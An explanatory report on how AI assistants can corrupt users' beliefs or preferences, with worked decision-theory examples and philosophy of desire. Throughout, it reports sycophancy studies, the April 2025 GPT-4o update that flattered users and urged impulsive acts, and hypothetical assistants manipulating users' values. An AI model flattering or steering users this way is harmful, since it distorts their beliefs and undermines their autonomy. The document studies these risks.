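# Belief corruption and preference corruption by AI assistants: how to tell them apart, measure them and notice them

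## Beliefs, preferences and the ways an assistant can distort them

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions or carry out tasks in conversation. People consult assistants about tax forms and symptoms, but also about quarrels, careers and politics, where a good answer depends partly on what the person cares about. The advice can do harm in two ways. In *belief corruption*, an assistant makes its user's beliefs less accurate, or leaves the user more confident than the evidence supports. In *preference corruption*, an assistant illegitimately changes what its user wants or values. What makes such a change illegitimate is disputed, since people also change their values for good reasons.

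People can usually check a false belief against the facts, but they have no such check for a shift in what they want, and may see nothing to correct.

### Beliefs, wants and values

Ana is deciding whether to cycle to work or take the bus. She believes the bus costs four euros a day, and she wants to cycle. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, an entry in an index of philosophy papers, distinguishes beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, so if the bus really costs two euros a day, Ana's belief is wrong and she should change it. A desire is supposed to get the world to match it, so if snow stops her from cycling, her desire is frustrated but not mistaken.

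Ana wants to cycle partly because she thinks it saves her money. This part of her wish is an *instrumental preference*, which means wanting something because of what one believes it will lead to. It would disappear if her employer offered her a free bus pass. She also likes riding, and would want to ride even if it didn't save her money or improve her health. That is a *terminal preference*, which means wanting something for its own sake, whatever one believes about its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the same phrase, "for its own sake", for the value a thing has in itself. But a terminal preference is a fact about a person, who can want something for its own sake even if it is worthless.

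Most real wants are mixtures, and Ana probably couldn't say how much of hers is about the money. Her behaviour won't show it either. According to the most widely held theory of desire, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions you *believe* are likely to bring it about. Action therefore depends on both belief and desire, so if Ana talks to an assistant on Sunday and takes the bus on Monday, either could have changed.

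Some philosophers reject such a clean split between beliefs and desires. They hold that wanting something is the same as believing it is good, so anyone who talked Ana out of believing that cycling is good would change a belief and a desire at once. David Lewis argued that this view leads to contradictions within standard decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires by different rules. Others have since defended modified versions of it. The distinction between belief corruption and preference corruption doesn't depend on settling this dispute. It requires only that some of Ana's wants would change if someone corrected her factual beliefs, and others would not.

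*Values* are the lasting priorities that guide a person's choices across many situations, so they are broader than either kind of preference. The psychologist Schwartz (2022), summarising his own theory of ten basic values, describes them as goals that apply beyond particular actions, are ranked by importance and guide choice through trade-offs. Ana ranks independence above security, which is partly why she cycles in traffic and why she left a safe job to work for herself. Schwartz calls values beliefs that are inseparable from feeling, but this report uses "belief" more narrowly. It groups Ana's ranking with preferences because the ranking doesn't describe the world.

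Schwartz also observes that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when a choice sets two cherished values against each other. If that is right, someone's ranking of their values could shift a long way before they noticed. *Value drift* is this kind of gradual change over repeated use of an assistant, whether or not anyone intends it, so talking Ana out of one bicycle ride would not count.

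### The forest that was called scrubland

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study that audited 1.5 million conversations with Claude, illustrates the distinction with a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. Suppose an assistant leads this person to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species. The person may care about wildlife as much as ever, but they support the development because they have the facts wrong. A single walk around the site could correct their belief.

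Now suppose the person knows exactly what the forest is. During a conversation they come under pressure, without realising it, to adopt the view that economic need should override the protection of nature. Walking around the site won't help, because they aren't mistaken about it. On this account, the problem is that the judgment isn't authentically theirs.

Both cases can also happen in reverse. An assistant could describe scrubland as wilderness, or press someone who puts jobs first to put nature first. Sharma and colleagues would count that as the same harm, because they judge it by the person's own values rather than a list of good ones.

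They add a case that fits neither kind of corruption. The person understands the forest accurately and values it, but is short of time and asks an assistant to draft a comment for the public consultation. The draft misstates their position, and they send it. Their action is wrong even though their belief and evaluation are intact, so a person's actions alone don't show whether an assistant distorted their beliefs or preferences.

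The example is ambiguous because an inauthentic value judgment is a single verdict, which may or may not change the person's values. The person might return to their old priorities the next morning and regret the judgment, or it might change what they care about from then on. A transcript of the conversation would look the same in both cases.

### How training on ratings produces sycophancy

The best-studied route to either harm is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or its own assessment support. Sycophancy comes largely from how developers train assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which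 the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

Some of those scores trace back to people. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choice. The usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, is

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

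where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Say Ana writes that she is sure helmets make no difference in a crash, and raters pick an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her 60% of the time. The reward model then has to score agreement higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41.

Training can magnify this slight lean. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales. If the model began with even odds between agreeing with Ana and correcting her, and $\beta$ is 5, the raters' 60–40 preference for agreement becomes odds of $1.5^5$, or 7.6 to 1, and the assistant agrees 88% of the time.

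Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases agreement with a user's error exactly when, among the answers the original model would give, agreement correlates positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$. Training therefore has almost nothing to amplify if the original model would almost never endorse the error. To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreement with the error earned the higher average reward. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and fell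 on the rest.

Researchers had suspected some years earlier that human ratings encouraged sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested five assistants of the time and found all of them sycophantic. When told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The paper also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also tended to prefer truthful answers. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

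The 2024 paper, however, attributes sycophancy only partly to ratings. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy grew during that stage, while selecting answers with the same reward model reduced others.

In the newest check, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three large sets of human ratings. Raters' preferred answers were more often the more validating ones, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of this margin came from cases where the user was right. The datasets differed on false moral or interpersonal claims. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena preferred the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a dataset that sampled five countries slightly preferred the less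 validating one. These results weaken the simple claim that people reward flattery. They don't refute the amplification argument, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these ratings and the argument requires only a modest preference for validation.

They also found that replacing human raters with an AI judge does not reliably remove the pressure to agree. Some of the judge's written criteria that stressed virtues such as supportiveness rewarded validation outright, and a small model trained on the selected criteria agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on their opposites. Placing a profile of the user just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement, by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

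Several of these pressures combined in a public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes this helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but the users in the trial liked the new version, and OpenAI launched it. The company began rolling the update back within days.

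Much of what that update did had little to do with facts. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on work by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, who use "social sycophancy" to mean blanket validation of a person's actions, perspectives and self-image. One user asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The user couldn't refute that praise by looking up a fact. It might give them a false belief about how others see the act, or it might nudge their standards, and we can't tell which from the reply alone.

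### When the assistant means well

We might hope to avoid these problems by building an assistant that is on its user's side. Researchers call the person or group whose wishes an AI system should serve its *principal*, and *intent alignment* is the goal of having the system try to do what its principal wants. Even if it tries, the assistant can still be ignorant, or wrong about its principal's psychology. *Instruction-following* is a form of intent alignment in which the system's main goal is to carry out its principal's instructions as the principal meant them. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, an essay from 2025, calls it the de facto primary target of current work. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to let its principal understand, correct, redirect and shut it down.

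In 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI safety, argued that even "aligned" AIs could unintentionally corrupt human values. Machine-learned systems do well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail badly on others, including *adversarial examples*, which someone has searched for because they cause failures. People also formed their values in a limited range of circumstances, and Dai saw no reason to expect those values to hold up better outside that range. A helpful AI might give people new powers faster than their moral development could keep pace, or offer them pleasures that part of their motivation can't resist. It might also respond to a sincere request for a moral argument with one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

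Dai argued that an AI trying to find out what people like most is in effect searching for adversarial examples to their values. Training on ratings looks like a crude search of this kind.

Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, which is easier to carry out than to defend against. An attacker can check whether the target has been persuaded, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

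The argument rests on an analogy and has no experimental support, and other safety researchers disputed it. One objection was that people can reason explicitly, notice when a situation is unfamiliar and slow down, and that such reasoning has coped well with a world very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both sometimes err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking. A more fundamental objection is that if a person's values are themselves the standard, it is hard to say what they could be wrong about, whereas an image classifier that takes a turtle for a rifle is wrong about the turtle. Anyone who calls a changed preference corrupted needs to answer this objection.

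Dai's argument and the research on sycophancy leave three questions open. Does sycophancy mostly give people false beliefs or change what they want? Do false beliefs later change people's values? Would an assistant built to do what its user intends be worse at noticing damage to the user's beliefs or to their preferences?

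## How to tell a changed belief from a changed preference

Ben and Carla each have a secure job and an idea for a business. Both would value success at 100, failure at −40 and keeping the job at 20, on a scale of how much each outcome matters to them. Decision theorists call these numbers *utilities*. The expected utility of quitting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

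$$EU(\text{quit}) = p\,U(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,U(\text{failure}),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success as the person sees it. Both put it at 0.3, which is what the evidence supports. Quitting is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−40) = 2, well below 20, so they stay.

Each of them spends an evening talking the plan over with an assistant and resigns the next day. Ben's assistant praised his plan until he raised his estimate of the chance of success to 0.5, which makes quitting worth 30 to him. Carla's estimate didn't change, but she now cares much less about security, so failure counts as only −10 for her and quitting is worth 23. As with Ana's bus ride, we can't tell from the resignations alone whether a belief or a preference changed.

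Suppose a friend shows them both good evidence that the chance is 0.3. Ben's figure drops back to 2 and he asks for his job back. Carla already knew the chance, so she still leaves. The assistant corrupted Ben's belief but changed Carla's preference. Whether it also corrupted her preference depends on what makes such a change illegitimate.

### Four tests and how they mislead

The friend's approach works as a general test. We can correct the belief and see whether the choice reverts. The test assumes that new information changes people's beliefs but not their tastes, a feature of the standard model of choice that Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy*. In practice, Ben may not accept the correction, so we should ask for his forecast again before interpreting what he does. Or he may accept it and still not go back, because his employer has hired someone else. It's safer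 to ask what he would do if he had the decision to make again.

Carla's −10 may also rest on a belief. Perhaps she cares about security as much as ever, but the assistant told her that her old employer would gladly take her back. Then her calm about failure is an instrumental preference, and it would end if she called the employer and learned that this was false. Telling her the chance of success would not correct this belief. Before concluding that her values changed, we have to correct her false beliefs about the consequences of failing as well as the chance of it.

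The test can also mislead when both the belief and the preference changed. Dev starts with the same numbers as Ben and Carla, and leaves his conversation with a slightly more optimistic forecast (0.4) and slightly less fear of failure (−30). Neither shift alone would have changed his decision, but together they raise the value he puts on quitting to 22. Told the true chance, he values quitting at 9 and returns to his original choice, so it looks as if only his belief had changed. Eva's conversation shifted both much further, to 0.5 and −10. She quits, and still quits after the correction, so it looks as if the assistant changed only her preferences, even though her forecast was also badly wrong.

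Asking people separately for their probabilities would catch both of these, because a forecast, unlike a yes-or-no choice, can show a partial shift. But people don't always report what they think. Ben has just resigned, so he has good reason to sound confident, to himself as well as to us. A forecast can also move without being corrupted, because someone who went from 0.1 to 0.3 may have learned something. We therefore need to compare the new forecast with the evidence and not just with the earlier one.

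To examine the preference itself, we can stipulate the facts and ask for a trade-off. "Suppose you would have exactly a 30% chance, and if it failed you would lose your savings and need six months to find similar work. Would you quit?" By varying the chance we can find the point at which a person switches, which in this model is

$$p^* = \frac{U(\text{job}) - U(\text{failure})}{U(\text{success}) - U(\text{failure})}.$$

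Before the conversations, everyone's switching point was 60/140, or 43%. Ben's is still 43%, because his utilities didn't change. Carla's has fallen to 27%.

| | Believed chance | Utility of failure | Value of quitting | Value after accepting the true chance | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before | 0.3 | −40 | 2 (stay) | 2 (stay) | 43% |
| Ben | 0.5 | −40 | 30 (quit) | 2 (stay) | 43% |
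| Carla | 0.3 | −10 | 23 (quit) | 23 (quit) | 27% |
| Dev | 0.4 | −30 | 22 (quit) | 9 (stay) | 38% |
| Eva | 0.5 | −10 | 45 (quit) | 23 (quit) | 27% |

The switching point separates all four people correctly, but only if they take the stipulation seriously. Ben may hear "30%" and think the figure applies to founders less determined than he is. People also accept more risk in hypothetical answers than in real decisions. And because the switching point is a ratio, it can't show which utility changed. If Carla had instead come to dislike her job, so that keeping it was worth −2 instead of 20, she would also switch at 27%. The test also needs a switching point from before the conversation, or from similar people who never had the conversation, and often neither is available afterwards.

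A fourth test is to look at unrelated situations. If Carla cares less about security in general, she should also be readier to put her savings into shares or let her insurance lapse. Ben's inflated view of one business shouldn't affect his insurance. This test suits values best because they are supposed to guide choices across many situations. But some false beliefs also affect many kinds of choices. If an assistant convinces Ben that he is exceptionally gifted, he may take more risks everywhere and appear to have become bolder. This is a realistic worry, because Sharma and colleagues found that users' views of their own identity and ability were among the common targets of potential reality distortion in conversations with Claude. The test can also miss a real but narrow change in preference. Carla may have stopped minding this particular failure and still be as careful as ever with her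 pension.

### Why choices alone never settle it

We would need these extra questions even if, instead of seeing a single choice, we could watch Ben choose among every possible gamble on his business. Economists have known for decades that such choices would still fit many combinations of belief and utility if we allow *state-dependent utility*, which means that the same outcome can matter more to a person in one state of the world than in another.

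The reason is simple algebra. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability someone gives to state $s$ and $u_s$ is their utility in that state, only the product $\mu(s)u_s$ affects their choices. So we can swap in any other belief $\tilde\mu$, as long as it also gives every state some chance, and cancel the difference by rescaling the utility:

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s.$$

Ben believes the business has a 0.5 chance of working. He would make all the same choices if he believed the chance was 0.3 but cared 5/3 as much about what happens if the business works and 5/7 as much about what happens if it doesn't. Quitting would then be worth 0.3 × 166.7 + 0.7 × (−28.6), which is still 30. Keeping the job would still be worth 20, because the same factors apply to it.

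The usual solution is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. Tsakas shows how misleading this can be with the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But money may be worth far more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery.

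This affects the second test. Researchers often pay people for accurate forecasts to give them a reason to answer honestly, but the payment acts as a bet on an outcome in which Ben already has a stake. If money would be more useful to him after a failure, he can hedge by reporting a lower chance of success than he believes. The published version of the paper, Tsakas (2025), warns that researchers studying wishful thinking may confuse such effects with real distortions of belief.

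Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial with equal chances of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so she can say how likely it is that he had the drug without hedging. She says 80% if he recovers and 40% if he stays paralysed. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these answers must average to the known 50%, which they do only if she gives recovery a 25% chance overall. A fifth of that, or 5%, is the chance that he gets the placebo and recovers. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, her forecast of recovery without the drug is 10%.

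An investigator could adapt this method for Ben, for example by telling him that a reviewer approved his plan and that the reviewer was equally likely to be an experienced investor or someone guessing. Ben cares whether the business succeeds, but whatever the result, he shouldn't care who wrote the review. The method still needs assumptions that his choices can't confirm, including the one about the reviewer, but they are easier to believe than the assumption that he has no stake in his own business.

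All of this assumes that people choose sensibly given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows exactly what someone would do in every situation still can't work out what they want, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function entirely.

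Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such silly ones. Among the simplest explanations of Carla's behaviour are that she wants nothing and just acts, and that all she wants is to do exactly what she does. A person who wants to fail but gets every decision backwards also behaves exactly like one who pursues success competently, and the description of the first is barely longer. They argue less formally that the explanation we would call reasonable is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify in detail how biased people are and in what ways.

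To choose among the explanations, we need what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People make them constantly and often agree, so the result is no reason to stop judging Ben and Carla. But we can't infer their preferences from behaviour alone. When we use the four tests, we assume that Ben's forecast expresses his belief and that he mostly does what he thinks will serve his ends.

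One of their own examples shows how much a correction can do once we grant this. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded that he probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be in love with him, have concluded from his confidence that he does have them, and want to flatter him by letting him win. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. As with Ben, we would learn what she wants by removing her uncertainty about the facts, in this case by watching her play a hand where she knows what Bob holds.

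Armstrong and Mindermann find another ambiguity in people whom a machine has manipulated. We can describe such a person as rationally pursuing a new goal, or as still having the old goal but being manipulated into acting against it. Both descriptions predict the same actions. Carla may still have valued security but resigned under the pressure of a long and exciting conversation. If she had waited a week, she might have decided to stay.

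Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to learn people's preferences from feedback. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that current methods don't separate preferences from beliefs, moods and passing urges. They think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function changed when only their beliefs did. One remedy they mention is to judge outcomes as the person would with correct beliefs, which is a version of the correction test. But they stress that any way of separating beliefs from preferences involves a normative stance.

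### The case for assuming that tastes don't change

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) dealt with the ambiguity more bluntly. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, where "price" includes time, effort and skill. In their account, people who come to want more good music after listening to a lot of it need not have changed their tastes. Listening builds skill, so each hour of music yields more enjoyment, and enjoyment in effect becomes cheaper. They explain rising heroin use similarly. Past use makes each dose less effective, and a user whose demand for euphoria barely responds to its price takes more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it.

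The policy helps us avoid concluding too quickly that someone's values have drifted. Suppose that after six months with an assistant, Carla writes more and phones her friends less. Before concluding that she cares less about friendship, we should ask whether writing just became easier. The assistant may also have made it cheaper to start a business by drafting the contracts and the website. In that case, she could have resigned from her job to start one with accurate beliefs and unchanged values.

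This policy can't settle whether a preference has changed, though, because it assumes from the start that none has. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis doesn't permit direct proof, and they defend it by how much it explains. An economist can always look for another hidden price, so anyone who applies the policy strictly will never find preference corruption. It works better as a rule to look for changed facts, costs and skills before looking for changed tastes.

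### Attention, narcissists and moral verdicts

Frank also starts with Ben's original numbers. Losing his pension accounts for −30 of his −40 for failure. His assistant spends the evening talking about freedom, creative work and difficult bosses. It says nothing false and doesn't argue that pensions are unimportant, but Frank never thinks of his pension. Failure therefore feels like −10 to him, and he quits, as Carla did.

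*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) gives a formal account of such cases. It represents each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which are "motivationally salient" for a person at a given time. When different dimensions become salient, the person's preferences can change without the person learning anything new. Dietrich and List developed the idea further in *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), where preferences depend on the salient properties of the options.

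Frank will pass a quiz on the facts, and if asked, he will say that his pension matters a lot to him. So we shouldn't call his belief corrupted, and it is too early to say that his values changed. The useful test is to mention the pension and do nothing else. If he goes back to his earlier choice, the assistant had drawn his attention away from it. Our other tests mention the pension by accident. A question that stipulates "you would lose your pension" reminds Frank of it, so his switching point returns to 43% and the test misses the assistant's effect. An investigator should therefore first ask him an open question, such as what he considered when he decided, and describe the consequences only afterwards.

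Some sentences contain both a factual claim and a value judgment. For example, an assistant that has heard one side of a quarrel might tell a woman that her boyfriend "is clearly a narcissist". Sharma and colleagues list this phrase as an example of reality distortion, but they also include "narcissistic" among the labels in their account of distorted value judgments. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap. They treat a judgment about someone's height as a matter of reality and a judgment about his moral character as a matter of value, and they classify other judgments by how close they come to questions of goodness.

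Part of the sentence is a prediction about the boyfriend: he lacks empathy, he will do this again, a psychologist would diagnose him. Another part condemns him and, in context, suggests that she should leave. We can test the first part by giving her better evidence, such as his side of the story or the opinion of someone who has examined him. If she then says that he was thoughtless that week and she overreacted, the damage was mainly to her beliefs. If she accepts that he has no disorder and isn't likely to repeat what he did, but now regards one forgotten birthday as unforgivable, the assistant may have changed her standards. Often it will have done both, so the whole conversation shouldn't be given a single label.

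Moral verdicts are harder to classify as beliefs or preferences. "You were right to cut your brother off" usually rests on facts, such as that he lied about a loan, and someone who learns that he didn't lie should give up the verdict. But two people can agree on everything the brother did and still disagree about whether it justifies cutting him off. Some philosophers hold that one of them is then mistaken about a moral fact, which would make their disagreement one of belief. Others think the two have different attitudes. For practical purposes, we can count any disagreement that remains once the ordinary facts are settled as one of preference, because no evidence about the brother would resolve it. This doesn't imply that morality is only a matter of taste.

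### Whether beliefs and desires are separate at all

The classic source for separating beliefs from desires is David Hume. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2008) summarises his view that desires are emotive attitudes that motivate action and play a very different role from beliefs, although the two are sometimes entangled. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a strong version, which holds that nobody acts without a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that reasoning can produce a new desire only by starting from an existing one.

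Opponents of Hume reply that some beliefs bring desires with them. If Ana really believes that it would be good to cycle tomorrow, then she must to some extent want to. David Lewis's argument that this leads to contradictions starts from a precise version of the claim, *Desire as Belief*. Let $A$ be the proposition that Ana cycles tomorrow and $\mathring{A}$ the proposition that it would be good if she did. The claim is that a rational person desires $A$ exactly as strongly as she believes $\mathring{A}$:

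$$V(A) = P(\mathring{A}).$$

Lewis also assumed *Invariance*, the principle that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is. After Ana learns $A$, her desire for it should equal $P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$, and by Invariance that desire should also equal her old one, $P(\mathring{A})$. So the two probabilities must always be equal.

$P(\mathring{A})$ and $P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$ can't always be equal. Suppose Ana treats $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. If she then learns that at least one of them is true, one combination is ruled out and $P(\mathring{A})$ rises to 2/3. But $P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$ is still 1/2, because the cases where she cycles are unaffected. Her desire to cycle would therefore have to be both 2/3 and 1/2. Lewis concluded that no rational person can satisfy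 Desire as Belief, except in trivial cases.

Philosophers disagree about what this proves. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues against the added assumption, Invariance. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, a proposition's desirability is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. As Ana becomes certain that she will cycle, hearing that she will is less like news, and its desirability approaches that of a statement she knew all along. So in Jeffrey's theory desirability does depend on probability, and Invariance is false. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that the proof rests on a false assumption, and notes that most critics had accepted the proof and disputed only its importance. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), for instance, strengthens the result and then offers ways around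 it, including that it may apply only to impossibly idealised agents. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest another way around it, which is that what counts as good may depend partly on the person's own state of mind.

The simple version of the thesis fails even if we reject Invariance. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a separate counterexample to any version in which things are either good or not. The version that survives is closer to a proposal in Broome (1991), *Desire, belief and expectation*, that a rational person desires things in proportion to how good she expects them to be. If Ana thinks that cycling is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or of 2, her desire to cycle should have a strength of 6. Broome argues that followers and opponents of Hume can both accept this.

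Even if some such thesis is true, beliefs and preferences are still different states. The thesis is about how a rational person's desires should match her beliefs about what is good, and people often want things they think are bad for them. It doesn't affect Ben's case, because he was wrong about the odds and evidence about the odds corrected his mistake.

The dispute matters more for Carla. Suppose her assistant persuaded her that security isn't worth much. An opponent of Hume could say that the assistant changed a belief, and that her desire followed as it should. But to call that belief false, we would have to know how much security is really worth, and we can't learn that from facts about her business. It is more practical to treat the change as one of preference and ask how the assistant caused it. If Sinhababu is right, an argument could have changed her preference only by appealing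 to something she already wanted, such as more time with her children, and she should be able to say what that was. If she can't, the argument probably didn't cause the change.

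## How to decide whether a changed preference has been corrupted

Ben left his conversation believing that his business had a 50% chance of success. Anyone can find out that this is too high by looking up how similar businesses have done, without knowing anything about the conversation. Carla left hers caring much less about security, but no statistics can show that she now cares too little. Her old utility of −40 for failure was no more accurate than her new −10, because neither number describes the world.

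We can't call every such change corruption, since a good talk with a friend might have had the same effect. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging influence, treats influence as acceptable unless some property makes it wrongful, and defines influence broadly enough to include all human communication. It is hard to say which property makes a change of preference wrongful. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several standards, and each works well in some cases and badly in others.

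### Asking Carla before or after

One standard is whether Carla herself approves, but her answer depends on when we ask. If someone had described the evening to her beforehand, she might have been horrified at the thought of gambling her savings, but afterwards she is glad it happened.

According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge may have changed the preferences that the person uses to judge it. By Paul and Sunstein's standard, a manipulator skilled enough to leave every victim satisfied would do nothing wrong. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn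 that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well, and she would end up eating badly but truly content.

Giving the earlier self the last word instead would rule out a lot of ordinary growing up, since few twelve-year-olds would approve of what they will want at thirty. Pettigrew proposes requiring the person's approval both before and after the change. If we have both, we have good reason to accept it. When the two answers conflict, as Carla's do, the change fails his test, but so would many changes that turn out to be improvements.

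### What a better-informed Carla would want

The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defines a person's *informed preferences* as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is a patient with pneumonia who wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. B would do nothing for him and medicine A is the best treatment, so his informed preference is for A. We can therefore call his wish for B mistaken without telling him what to value. If an assistant had convinced him that B was the best treatment, that would be belief corruption.

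This standard doesn't help with Carla, because she already has the facts. Even if the old and the new Carla both had complete information, one might stay in her job and the other resign. Harsanyi presumes that most patients in great pain would want to go on using strong painkillers, but he mentions that Freud, an informed patient, refused them in his last illness because he cared more about keeping a clear head.

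We therefore have to decide whether to use Carla's informed preferences from before the conversation or after it. The philosopher Richard Brandt pointed out that changing desires are a problem for theories that measure people's good by what they want. Harsanyi replied that his theory needs only a person's *present* informed preferences and can ignore past and future ones. But if we use Carla's informed preferences from the morning after her conversation, we judge the assistant's work by preferences that the assistant produced.

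Harsanyi excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste people talk themselves into because it is fashionable. If Carla has only persuaded herself that she is a free spirit, her new preference may be spurious too. But his examples are no reason to exclude a preference she now sincerely holds.

Some philosophers ask more of the judge than information. Brandt described an ideal observer who is also calm, impartial and vividly imaginative, and Roderick Firth thought that such an observer would have to be omniscient. Nobody can reach that state, so nobody can report what they would want in it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, considers the related idea that an AI is giving counsel if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection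 in good conditions, and manipulating them if it moves them away. This captures much of what we mean by "counsel" and "manipulation". But we don't know what Carla would conclude, and her conclusion might depend on which books she read first.

### What would have happened without the assistant

We could also compare Carla with the person she would have become anyway. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an assistant influences someone if that person changes differently than they would have with an assistant that did nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) caps the distance between the preferences we would expect with a system and those we would expect under a baseline, both at each step and in total over time.

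A comparison like this is the right way to find out whether the assistant caused the change, since Carla may have been growing restless for months, but it can't show that the change was bad. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* objects to a formula for corrigibility that uses a no-assistant baseline, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. The baseline may also be worse than what the assistant did, since without the assistant Carla might have spent the evening with a cousin who sells get-rich-quick courses.

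Someone also has to choose the baseline. Researchers who study social media have compared recommendation algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations and having no platform. In *Constructive Alignment*, the appropriate choice depends on a person's culture and development. For Carla, the baseline might be an evening alone or an evening with a different assistant, and the answer might depend on which we choose.

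### Whether she reasoned her way there

Perhaps we should look at how the preference changed instead of what it became. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) observes that people have preferences about how their preferences form, which it calls *preference-change preferences*. Carla might welcome a change that came from weighing arguments and resent the same change if it came from flattery. The paper cites the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act similarly prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways.

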